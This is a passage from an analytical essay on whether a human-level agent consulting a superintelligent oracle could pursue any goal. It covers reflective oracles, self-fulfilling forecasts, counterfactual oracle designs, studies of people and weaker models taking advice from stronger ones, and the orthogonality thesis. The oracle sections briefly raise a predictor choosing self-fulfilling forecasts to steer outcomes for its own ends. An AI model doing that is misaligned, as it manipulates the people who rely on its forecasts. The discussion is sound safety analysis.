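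The agent can avoid this by asking about a whole policy, a rule that specifies what it will do after anything it might observe. For example, the policy might be to hire health workers, then switch to nets if deaths have fallen by less than a tenth after two years. The policy settles every later choice, so the oracle can forecast its results without predicting any later advice. But the agent has to write the policy and then follow it. If it asks again in year three and switches to something better, the original forecast no longer describes what the agent is doing.

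Everitt and colleagues call this kind of change of mind time inconsistency. They avoid it by fixing an end date and working backwards. If the end date is year ten, no later advice can affect the choice made then, so the oracle can work out what the agent would do in each situation. It can use this to work out the choices in year nine, and so on back to the present. An oracle that answers value questions has to do something like this anyway. The calculation may be enormous, but it isn't circular. An evidential agent complicates this, because it can treat either its next action or its whole policy as evidence about the hidden state, and these can give different answers.

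Real circularity arises when two systems try to predict each other at the same time, as the agent and the manufacturer might. If each simulates the other, the simulations contain further simulations and neither ever finishes. Circularity also arises if an agent reacts to a prediction by doing the opposite. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) showed in *Reflective Oracles* that an oracle in the mathematical sense can answer consistently in both cases if it sometimes answers at random.

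A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may consult the same oracle. The answer must be yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Consider a program that asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite. A definite yes makes it output 0, and a definite no makes it output 1, so both are wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the rules allow the random answer.

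Fallenstein and colleagues use this to build an agent that decides by asking the oracle a single question. Suppose the agent is choosing between the malaria programme with a 60 per cent chance of success (action 1) and the one with an 18 per cent chance (action 0). It writes a program that simulates the world once under each action. The program outputs 1 if only action 1 succeeds, 0 if only action 0 succeeds, and otherwise picks 1 or 0 with a fair coin toss. It therefore outputs 1 with probability (0.60 − 0.18 + 1) / 2 = 0.71. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is more than one half, and the answer is yes exactly when action 1 is better. The simulated world can contain other agents that use the same oracle. When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

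*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that learn. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, treats itself as outside the world. The paper's agents instead consider hypotheses about a whole "universe" that includes themselves, and predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent will learn to predict correctly if the true universe is among its hypotheses. That condition is hard to meet when several agents are learning about each other, because adding a rival's policy to an agent's hypotheses changes the agent's best policy. The rival's hypotheses must then include that new policy, which changes the rival's best policy in turn.

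They show that reflective oracles solve this problem, and they prove that an alternative exists, called the reflective universal inductor. It predicts by averaging over programs, much as AIXI does, but these programs can consult the inductor itself. Reflective oracles have to assign an arbitrary output to a program that runs forever without answering, while the inductor leaves such programs out of its average. However, an agent using the inductor can ask it only a bounded number of questions before each action and can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. These limits would matter little to an agent with a ten-year target.

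An agent that reasons evidentially treats its own choice as evidence of what others will do, so two identical copies of it in a prisoner's dilemma can each learn to cooperate. An agent that asked only what would happen if its action were imposed from outside would betray its copy.

These results make it much harder to argue that an oracle could never predict an agent that consults it, but they don't show how to build such an oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that a reflective oracle can be "limit computable", which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, with no way of telling when they have. Kusum also proves that a predictor built on such an oracle does well when events follow a rule that can be computed from its own forecasts, as they would if people acted on those forecasts in some regular way.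 The predictor's total loss exceeds that of the correct rule by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the rule, not on the number of forecasts.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy about actions that nobody takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in their general setting, an agent can judge almost any behaviour to be best while holding beliefs that its experience never contradicts. If the malaria oracle wrongly forecasts that changing the import rule would lead to riots, the agent leaves the rule alone, and nobody discovers the mistake.

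### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some predictions influence what they predict. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys research on such predictions. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this influence made reliable economic forecasting impossible.

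Let R(p) be the true probability of an event after the oracle has announced a probability of p. A forecast is correct once announced if p = R(p), and mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Suppose that depositors are nervous about a bank. A forecast below one half reassures most of them, and the chance of a run is then 10 per cent. A forecast above one half sends them to withdraw their money, and the chance is 90 per cent. If the oracle announces 10 per cent, it is right, and if it announces 90 per cent, it is also right. The requirement of accuracy rules out 30 per cent but can't decide between these two, even though the choice largely determines whether the bank survives. (Whether an oracle would make that choice for ends of its own is a separate question.)

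Other situations have no correct forecast. Suppose the central bank lends the bank money if the forecast chance of a run is above 50 per cent, which cuts the actual chance to 10 per cent, and does not lend if the forecast is below 50 per cent, which leaves the actual chance at 90 per cent. Any forecast above 50 per cent is then too high, and any forecast below it is too low. A forecast of exactly 50 per cent is also wrong, because the actual chance is 10 per cent if the central bank lends and 90 per cent if it does not.

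There is no fixed point here because the central bank's response is abrupt. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a fixed point always exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. For example, if the bank's help increased gradually with the forecast, so that R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, a forecast of 50 per cent would come true. The oracle could find it by repeatedly replacing its forecast with the result it would produce, which gives 90, 18, 76, 30 and 66 per cent and eventually approaches 50. When the bank responds abruptly, the same method alternates between 90 and 10 forever.

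Randomised forecasts can partly get around the jump. If the oracle announced 49 per cent half the time and 51 per cent the other half, runs would happen half the time on average, as forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find randomised forecasts that pass a wide range of checks against average outcomes, however abruptly people react. But passing these checks does little to make a forecast useful for decisions. A depositor who hears "about 50 per cent" learns very little when the true chance is always either 10 or 90 per cent.

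Perdomo also shows that a forecast can match the outcomes perfectly and still explain none of the variation in them. In the simplest case, the public believes whatever the oracle announces, so R(p) = p and every forecast is correct. If the oracle announces 50 per cent, the chance of a run becomes 50 per cent, and if it announces zero, the bank is certain to survive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish between reducing a predictor's errors by learning how the world is and reducing them by steering the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

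Much of this difficulty disappears if an agent with a goal treats the announcement as one of its actions. It can privately ask the oracle, "What is the chance of a run if I publish a forecast of 10 per cent?" and then ask the same about 90. Each question has one correct answer. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 proposal likewise treats published predictions as imposed actions. If there are several fixed points, code outside the predictor chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. If there are none, the code can choose the forecast with the smallest error. With the abrupt central bank, that would be about 50 per cent, which is still wrong by 40 points. Armstrong's agent uses a simpler criterion, its goal G. If it wants the bank to survive, it publishes 10 per cent. Having two correct forecasts to choose from then gives the agent and oracle an extra way to achieve G.

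### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which cannot increase its reward through the effects of its answers. Before anyone reads an answer, a random device decides whether to erase it. Usually the device keeps the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally the device erases the answer, and an automatic system later scores the forecast against the outcome. If the true value is F and the forecast is o, the score could be −(F − o)². The oracle gets its best expected score by reporting the average value of F in a world where nobody reads the forecast.

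One test of the design used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. For a company that would have made 6 without any forecast, the correct unread forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only published forecast that would have come true is 10.5.

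This is a serious limitation for an agent that intends to act on the answer. If the malaria agent asks how many people will die in year ten, the oracle forecasts what will happen if the agent gets no advice. To learn what a programme would achieve, the agent has to commit to running it whenever the device erases the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly argue that an oracle's answer about a medical treatment is useful only if doctors really try the treatment when the answer is erased.

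If the agent asks about 100 programmes in turn and the device has a 1 per cent chance of erasing each answer, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will erase at least one. The agent must then spend its ten-year budget on a programme that may be terrible. Erasing one answer in a million reduces this risk to about one in 10,000, but the oracle learns only from erased answers, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that erases answers only inside the oracle's model of the world, so no real answers are lost, but the forecasts then depend on that model being right.

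A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can still serve as a warning. An agent that learns how many people would die if nobody warned it can try to prevent those deaths. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also suggests having the predictor answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that someone who has just read the answer knows this assumption is false. People consult oracles because they want the answer to influence them, so where that influence matters, the oracle has described a different world from the one they are in.

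### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig would let the oracle's answer influence the outcome but would stop the oracle from choosing between fixed points, which are predictions that become correct if announced. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. A probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would become correct if the oracle announced it. An oracle that picked one of them would be deciding something about her company for reasons that weren't in her question, so Heitzig proposes that it report a set of probabilities.

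Heitzig requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of it and acted on that part. The oracle reports the smallest such set, which a theorem of Knaster and Tarski guarantees exists, even when people react abruptly. Requiring only that the set contain the true probability would be too weak. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 would both meet that requirement, so the oracle would still have to choose, and the useless answer "between 0 and 1" would always meet it.

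The calculation starts with what would happen if the oracle declined to answer. Suppose the chance of a run on the first bank would then be 30 per cent. If depositors heard "30 per cent", they would be reassured and the chance would fall to 10, so the answer must include 10 as well as 30. If they heard "10 per cent", the chance would stay at 10. Suppose also that the oracle reports intervals, and that depositors react to any range below one half as they would to a single figure below one half. The answer is then "10 to 30 per cent". If the chance without a forecast were 60 per cent, the answer would be "60 to 90". For the bank with the abrupt central bank, where no single figure is correct, the same procedure gives "10 to 90", provided that the chance of a run after an ambiguous range lies between those extremes.

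The starting point matters a great deal, since the answer "10 to 30" leaves out 90, which is equally self-fulfilling. Heitzig also proposes a second version that includes every fixed point. In a numerical version of the startup example, the smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40, while the second version covers all values from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

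Either version complicates the agent's decision. Armstrong's rule is to take the action with the highest P(G | a), which requires a single figure for each action. If one programme has a 45 to 70 per cent chance of success and another has 50 to 60, a cautious agent would choose the second and a hopeful agent the first. The agent needs a further rule for choosing between such ranges, which the oracle's answers don't provide.

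### How much accuracy the agent can count on

The malaria agent can avoid most of these difficulties if it describes what it already knows, asks about imposed actions unless it accepts evidential decision theory, and specifies the policy it will follow afterwards. It should also keep the answers private where it can. A forecast of deaths under a stated programme can then affect the result only in minor ways, such as by encouraging or discouraging the staff, since mosquitoes don't react to forecasts. For goals of this kind, the agent has to take more care because observed and imposed actions differ, but this difference hardly weakens the premise that the oracle is accurate. The agent's later choices weaken the premise somewhat more, because a real oracle would have to approximate calculations whose results the mathematical oracles have by definition.

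Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts do more damage where many people react to the same information, as in banking, financial markets and elections. The agent may not be able to keep a forecast secret for long, since a bank's other depositors can guess it when an agent known to consult an oracle withdraws its money. If those depositors also have oracles, the agent may have to accept a wide range or a random answer from its own. But human experts face the same reactions with worse information, so the agent and oracle together could still outperform them without a correct forecast for every action.

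Errors about actions that the agent never takes are harder to detect. The agent compares a hundred forecasts and acts on one, so it can check only that one against what happens. Heitzig raises the same problem for published answers, since people see only the reaction to the answer the oracle gave. A good causal model can predict the results of the other actions, but the agent has to take those predictions on trust unless it sometimes tries a programme that the oracle doesn't recommend.

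## What happens when people and weaker models consult a stronger one

So far, the malaria agent has asked sensible questions, understood the answers and believed them. Real people often fail to do one of these when they take advice. Nobody has been able to test a superintelligent oracle, but researchers have measured how well people and weaker AI models do when they consult a stronger model.

The most useful experiments give three scores on the same tasks: C for the consulter alone, A for the adviser alone, and T for the two together. The share of the adviser's advantage that reaches the consulter is then

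share = (T − C) / (A − C)

A share of 1 means that the consulter does as well as the adviser would have, and a share of 0 means that the advice made no difference. Armstrong's pair can be superintelligent with a share well below 1, because it only has to beat the best human. Suppose the malaria agent has a 10 per cent chance of reaching its target without an oracle, the best health minister has a 40 per cent chance, and a superintelligent agent in the same job has a 75 per cent chance. The pair then beats the minister if the share exceeds (40 − 10) / (75 − 10), or about 0.46.

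### Where medical advice gets lost

In one randomised study, people who consulted a stronger model gained hardly any of its advantage. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to judge medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

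When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group, which used ordinary search, chose the course of action about equally well but was better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high, though it still did so in less than half of cases.

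About half of the loss happened before the right answer reached the user. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with about 95 per cent when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how much the model's reply could help. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

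The rest of the loss happened after the model had given a correct answer. The model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of them were correct. Users put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7 per cent of those were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Participants would have named a relevant condition about twice as often if they had listed everything the model suggested.

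The malaria agent could fail in both ways. It might forget to tell the oracle that half of its health workers are on strike, and then get a forecast that would be accurate if there were no strike. Choosing among the answers should be easier for it, because it only has to find the highest probability, while the participants had several plausible suggestions and little basis for choosing between them.

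Armstrong's consulter is also an AI, and AI consulters may lose less of the stronger model's accuracy than people do. When Bean and colleagues had one language model play the patient and consult another, the patient model named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases. That is still far below 95 per cent, and the patient model may already have known some of the answers.

### Losing the answer by rephrasing the question

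Medical scenarios are long, so it is unsurprising that people leave things out. But the same thing happens with short exam questions. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, recruited 650 people to answer multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396, some alone and some with the help of a chatbot. Participants couldn't copy and paste the question, so they had to put it in their own words. These are the results for GPT-4o when participants could consult it straight away:

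| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Together | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 67% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 66% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 53% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 69% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | no gap to recover |

In maths and physics, people recovered between half and slightly more than two-thirds of the gap. In the moral scenarios, people and GPT-4o were equally good alone and seemed to do better together, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

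Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a person consulting GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly 50 times out of 50. In 36 per cent of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the person didn't use it. In the other 64 per cent, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. The person had usually asked a slightly different question, often one that left out a number or condition needed to solve the problem.

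People gained less from a better adviser than the models' own scores would suggest. Alone, GPT-4o scored an average of 25 percentage points higher than Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. When people consulted the two models, the difference shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. Users sometimes noticed the smaller model's mistakes, which helped to narrow the gap, but the main cause was badly stated questions. An agent can learn to state its questions better. This matters because if most improvements in an adviser were lost in this way, even a huge improvement might do little for the person asking.

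### When people overrule a better adviser

Before chatbots became common, most experiments on AI advice used systems that recommended a decision, which a person could accept or reject. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

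The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people did several tasks using the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

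Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. In the hotel review task, people would have gained another four points by always accepting the AI's answer.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to search the literature and extract the results, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, so an average result with AI beats about 70 per cent of the results that people achieve alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone,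 the people or the AI. So better models have not removed the loss, at least in the experiments published so far.

The newer analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments might explain this. Armstrong's pair divides the work this way, since the oracle forecasts and the agent proposes and acts. By contrast, in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, usually on a question both had tried to answer in full.

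People and an AI can also divide the work case by case. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI settled the cases it was confident about, and human raters (264 took part in the study) settled the rest by majority vote. This combination was more accurate than the AI alone. It was right 89.3 per cent of the time when the raters worked unaided, and 91.3 per cent when they could see the evidence the AI had found. It worked because the raters were useful on the cases where the AI was unsure. An agent whose oracle makes better forecasts than any human would rarely have a reason to substitute its own forecasts, and would do best to accept all of the oracle's.

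Practice may help people learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the experiments gave people no way to learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The combination of human and AI tended to do better in the experiments that did, though the evidence is tentative. The malaria agent would get such feedback slowly if it waited for annual death figures, but it could practise on questions about next week.

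### Advice that someone has to carry out

Consulting a model can help a great deal when the task is to find the right answer. In the trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases, half of them with a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of students with the model got it right and none of the others did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On many of the tests, novices with access scored close to or above the models alone.

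The results are much weaker when someone has to act on the advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices did practical work in a real laboratory. Those with language models got further through the procedures but weren't more likely to finish. Participants who used the models more didn't do better, and between the second and eighth weeks users became less confident that the models were helpful. One explanation is that the manual work was the hard part. Another, which the study raises, is that novices didn't know how to get the best out of the models, in which case some of the potential benefit was again lost because of how people asked for help.

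*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya with 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, about half of whom had a language model built into their record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of 4,693 patients in the group with the model and 2.0 per cent of 4,654 in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the uncertainty ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Failures were so rare that even a much better adviser could have prevented only about two per hundred patients.

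These trials matter for the malaria agent because its plans reduce deaths only if nurses and drivers carry them out. But the agent can ask the oracle for a plan that needs little skill, whereas the laboratory novices all had to complete set procedures.

### Weaker models with stronger advisers

A closer counterpart to Armstrong's human-level AI is a cheap model that does the work and consults an expensive one. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a commercial version. The cheaper model uses the tools and writes the result, while the stronger model, Opus 4.6, sees the shared record of the work and returns a short plan, a correction or an instruction to stop. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web, the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7 per cent alone and 41.2 per cent with advice from Opus. The score with advice was still 29 per cent lower than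 that of Sonnet 4.6, a model priced between the two, working alone. Anthropic gives no score for Opus alone, so we don't know what share of it Haiku reaches with advice.

Sonnet gained only 2.7 percentage points from consulting Opus on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests models on fixing problems in real software. Anthropic averaged five runs of 300 problems. It turned off Sonnet's extended thinking only in the runs with advice, so the advice may have been worth somewhat more than 2.7 points.

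In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) measured all three scores. Their weaker model was Gemini 3 Flash, set to think briefly, and the adviser was Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to think at length. The weaker model could ask for advice at most four times per task. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Test | Number of tasks | Weaker model alone | Adviser alone | Together | Share |
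|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 50 | 18.0% | 62.0% | 48.0% | 68% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 50 | 21.3% | 51.3% | 34.7% | 44% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 40 | 72.5% | 98.3% | 93.3% | 81% |

In two of the three tests, the share is well above the 46 per cent the malaria agent would have needed in the earlier example. The adviser saw the current record of the work, so the weaker model didn't have to describe its situation from memory, as people in the medical study had to. This probably explains part of the difference in results, though the tasks were also very different.

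In 58 per cent of the software tasks that the weaker model still failed, the main cause was that it ignored advice. People who checked a sample of the failures confirmed that it had received relevant advice. It rarely ignored advice in customer service tasks. An agent that always takes the action with the highest forecast can't ignore advice when it chooses an action, but it can when it has to turn a long plan into hundreds of small steps.

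### How often to ask, and when

In these tests, a separate small program decided when the weaker model should consult the adviser. At each decision point, it considered how far the work had progressed, whether the latest output contained an error, and whether the adviser had already helped. It had learned from practice tasks which of these situations made a consultation worthwhile, given a small charge for each one. Sowietzki and colleagues compared this with simpler arrangements on the software tasks:

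| When the weaker model gets advice | Consultations per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 18.0% |
| Once, at the start | 1 | 24.0% |
| At random moments | 2.53 | 28.0% |
| When the weaker system decides to ask | 0.41 | 29.3% |
| At every opportunity | up to 4 | 34.0% |
| At the start, at the end and when stuck | 2.75 | 41.3% |
| When the learned program decides | 2.78 | 48.0% |
| At every opportunity | up to 10 | 54.7% |

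The model solved 20 percentage points more of the tasks with well-timed consultations than with about the same number at random times. When it asked at every opportunity with a limit of four consultations, it did poorly, probably because it used them up early. The learned program saved more than half of its consultations until just before the model submitted its work, when the adviser could catch mistakes. Raising the limit to ten improved results a lot on software tasks and only a little on command-line tasks, but made them worse in customer service.

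When the system had to decide for itself whether to ask, it asked rarely, and mostly near the end. An agent that doesn't notice its own mistakes won't know when it needs help. The malaria agent has less reason to ration its questions, since the oracle answers each one in a millisecond. It could ask about every decision in advance, provided it recognised that it was making one.

Timing also matters a lot in chess, where the adviser can be far better than any human. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a rating of 1500, roughly the level of a player past the beginner stage. In some games, a copy rated 3190, stronger than the world champion, chose a few of White's moves. Each score is an average over a million games, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

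White scored about 0.51 without help. One strong move at a random moment made no difference, and five at random moments raised the score only to 0.585. One well-timed move raised it to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. Four moves, chosen by a simpler rule, raised it to 0.907. By the usual rating formula, the adviser playing alone would win practically every game, so one well-timed move closed about 39 per cent of the gap between White's unaided score and the adviser's, two closed about 63 per cent, and four closed about 81 per cent.

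However, the strong engine chose those moments, not the weak one. It monitored the whole game, estimated how much White would gain from a strong move now, and compared this with the likely gain from waiting. An oracle that only answers questions can't interrupt, so the player would have to ask before every move whether to take advice. That would be easy in chess, but the player might as well ask for the best move every time, like the novice who plays by move values.

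Keren also found that people are worse than engines of the same rating at turning an advantage into a win. Allowing for this would lower the score with one well-timed move from about 0.71 to about 0.63, because the weaker player still has to win the position that the move creates. This may partly explain why *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that superhuman engines' evaluations often have limited practical value for human players. A position that Stockfish would easily win may be very hard for a club player, who would do better with a simpler one.

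### From assistants to a pure predictor

Of these advisers, only the chess engine was far better than every human at its task. A much better adviser might lose more of its advantage, because its best ideas would be harder to explain. This matters only when the consulter has to understand the answer to use it. The malaria agent can use a budget for 50 districts without understanding it, just as a player can use a chess move, but it would have to understand advice on how to calm an angry minister.

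Developers also trained most of the language models in these studies to be helpful assistants, whereas Bengio's proposed predictor would only estimate probabilities. An assistant can ask about a missing symptom or suggest a better question. A pure predictor would give the correct probability for the facts it was given, so someone who forgot to mention that their headache came on suddenly might be dangerously reassured by an accurate answer. The user would have to ask it which further facts would change the answer most.

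A predictor would be more consistent. If it had learned that two descriptions meant the same thing, it would give them the same probability, so the two people with symptoms of a brain haemorrhage would have received the same warning. A probability is also harder to misread than a conversation that mentions several possible diseases. None of these experiments tested people with such a predictor, so it is unknown whether these gains would outweigh the losses.

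## What the argument shows about the orthogonality thesis

Armstrong used the oracle and agent to show what people have to give up if they reject the orthogonality thesis. If the thesis is wrong, Armstrong argues, then nobody can build an oracle. In the opposite direction, the inference runs as follows:

1. For more or less any goal G, someone could build a human-level agent that has it.
2. If someone could also build a superintelligent oracle, the agent could consult it.
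3. The two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G.
4. So if someone could build an oracle, superintelligent agents could have more or less any goal.

Armstrong states the argument as a contrapositive. Suppose that no superintelligent agent could have the final goal of counting the sand on Boracay. Then either nobody could build even an average agent with that goal, or nobody could build an oracle, or the two together wouldn't be superintelligent. Armstrong has already argued that human-level agents can have almost any goal, and he assumes that the pair would be superintelligent, so the supposition implies that nobody could build an oracle.

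The pair may run out of good ideas or lose a live negotiation to the best human, so a critic could instead deny that it is superintelligent. But these weaknesses would be an odd reason to reject the orthogonality thesis, because they depend on how fast the agent thinks, how many options it can list and how easily it can measure G, not on whether G is wise or moral. An agent that wanted to raise malaria deaths would gain about as much from the oracle as one that wanted to halve them.

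### Possible, buildable and likely

The argument might show that a superintelligent agent with goal G is possible in principle, that humans could build one, or that they probably will.

Armstrong's main argument that the orthogonality thesis holds in principle doesn't use the oracle. AIXI and Laplace's demon can serve any measurable goal but need impossible resources. He therefore imagines asking a designer with such resources to produce an AI that could run in our world and would achieve the designer's goal. If the designer would succeed, an AI with that goal can exist, even though the designer can't. The oracle argument reaches the same conclusion from a less far-fetched assumption, that an oracle is possible.

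The argument's conclusion about what humans could build is also conditional. If they can build an oracle and a human-level agent with goal G, they can build the pair. Armstrong says his results don't "prove" the thesis for agents that humans could build, though they make it more likely. For those agents, he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little.

He wants to rule out two views. "Convergence" is the view that every superintelligence humans design would have one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the weaker view that there are large categories of goals none of them could have. His main argument against convergence is that designers would do everything they could to prevent it, because an AI whose goals drifted would no longer do what they built it for. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness, since some goals might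 be out of reach however hard designers tried. The oracle argument works better against incompleteness because the same oracle can serve any agent, so a goal is out of reach only if no human-level agent could have it.

The argument doesn't show which goals are likely. Armstrong expects a specific team to build the first AIs by specific methods, and he thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. In his 2012 draft, he went further and predicted that the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, because people would know by then which goals to expect. One reader of the draft compared all possible minds to all possible arrangements of a person's molecules, which are hardly relevant to what that person's children might be like.

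### Whether an agent's forecasts depend on its goal

Armstrong supports the argument by pointing out that any superintelligence has to look ahead, design actions, predict their consequences and choose the best one. Someone who denies orthogonality must therefore hold that only AIs with certain goals can have these abilities, and that an AI would lose them if its goal changed. For example, a superintelligent agent might forecast malaria deaths in order to reduce them. To increase them, it would only have to prefer actions with a higher forecast number of deaths, and it is hard to see why this would make its forecasts worse.

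Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article by Yudkowsky, makes a similar case without an oracle. Suppose aliens offered to pay people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips a policy would produce, or searching for a policy that produced many. The first task is a forecast question and the second is a plan question, and neither requires an opinion on whether paperclips are worth having. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need the same answers and could find them the same way.

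The argument assumes that skill at prediction is general. A chess network can estimate the chance of winning from any chess position but can't predict anything about malaria. A superintelligent agent might likewise be good only at predicting what matters to its own goal, and its forecasts would then be little use to an agent with a different goal.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that bears on this. They consider an agent that can take any of a large family of goals as an input. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal in the family, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem says that the agent's choices then determine the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at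 most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the mouse on the icy floor, P was 0.75 for a step to the right. If the mouse had a δ of 0.1 on sequences of 101 subgoals, its choices would reveal P to within 0.065. The choices of a mouse that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but on sequences of 10,001 subgoals, would reveal P to within 0.02. An agent can't be even moderately good at very long tasks without having learned a great deal about its environment.

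The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the mouse's first move commits it to betting either that at most k of its next 100 attempts to step right from the middle square will succeed, or that more than k will. The mouse wins if its bet is correct. A perfect mouse bets on "more than k" while k is below 75 and switches to "at most k" at 75. An observer who tries every k and finds where the mouse switches learns that P is about 0.75, without looking inside the mouse.

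The assumptions are strong. The environment has finitely many states, the agent always knows which state it is in, and the probabilities never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events such as death. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and to agents that can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. But the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, and it may fail if the agent is penalised for being slow.

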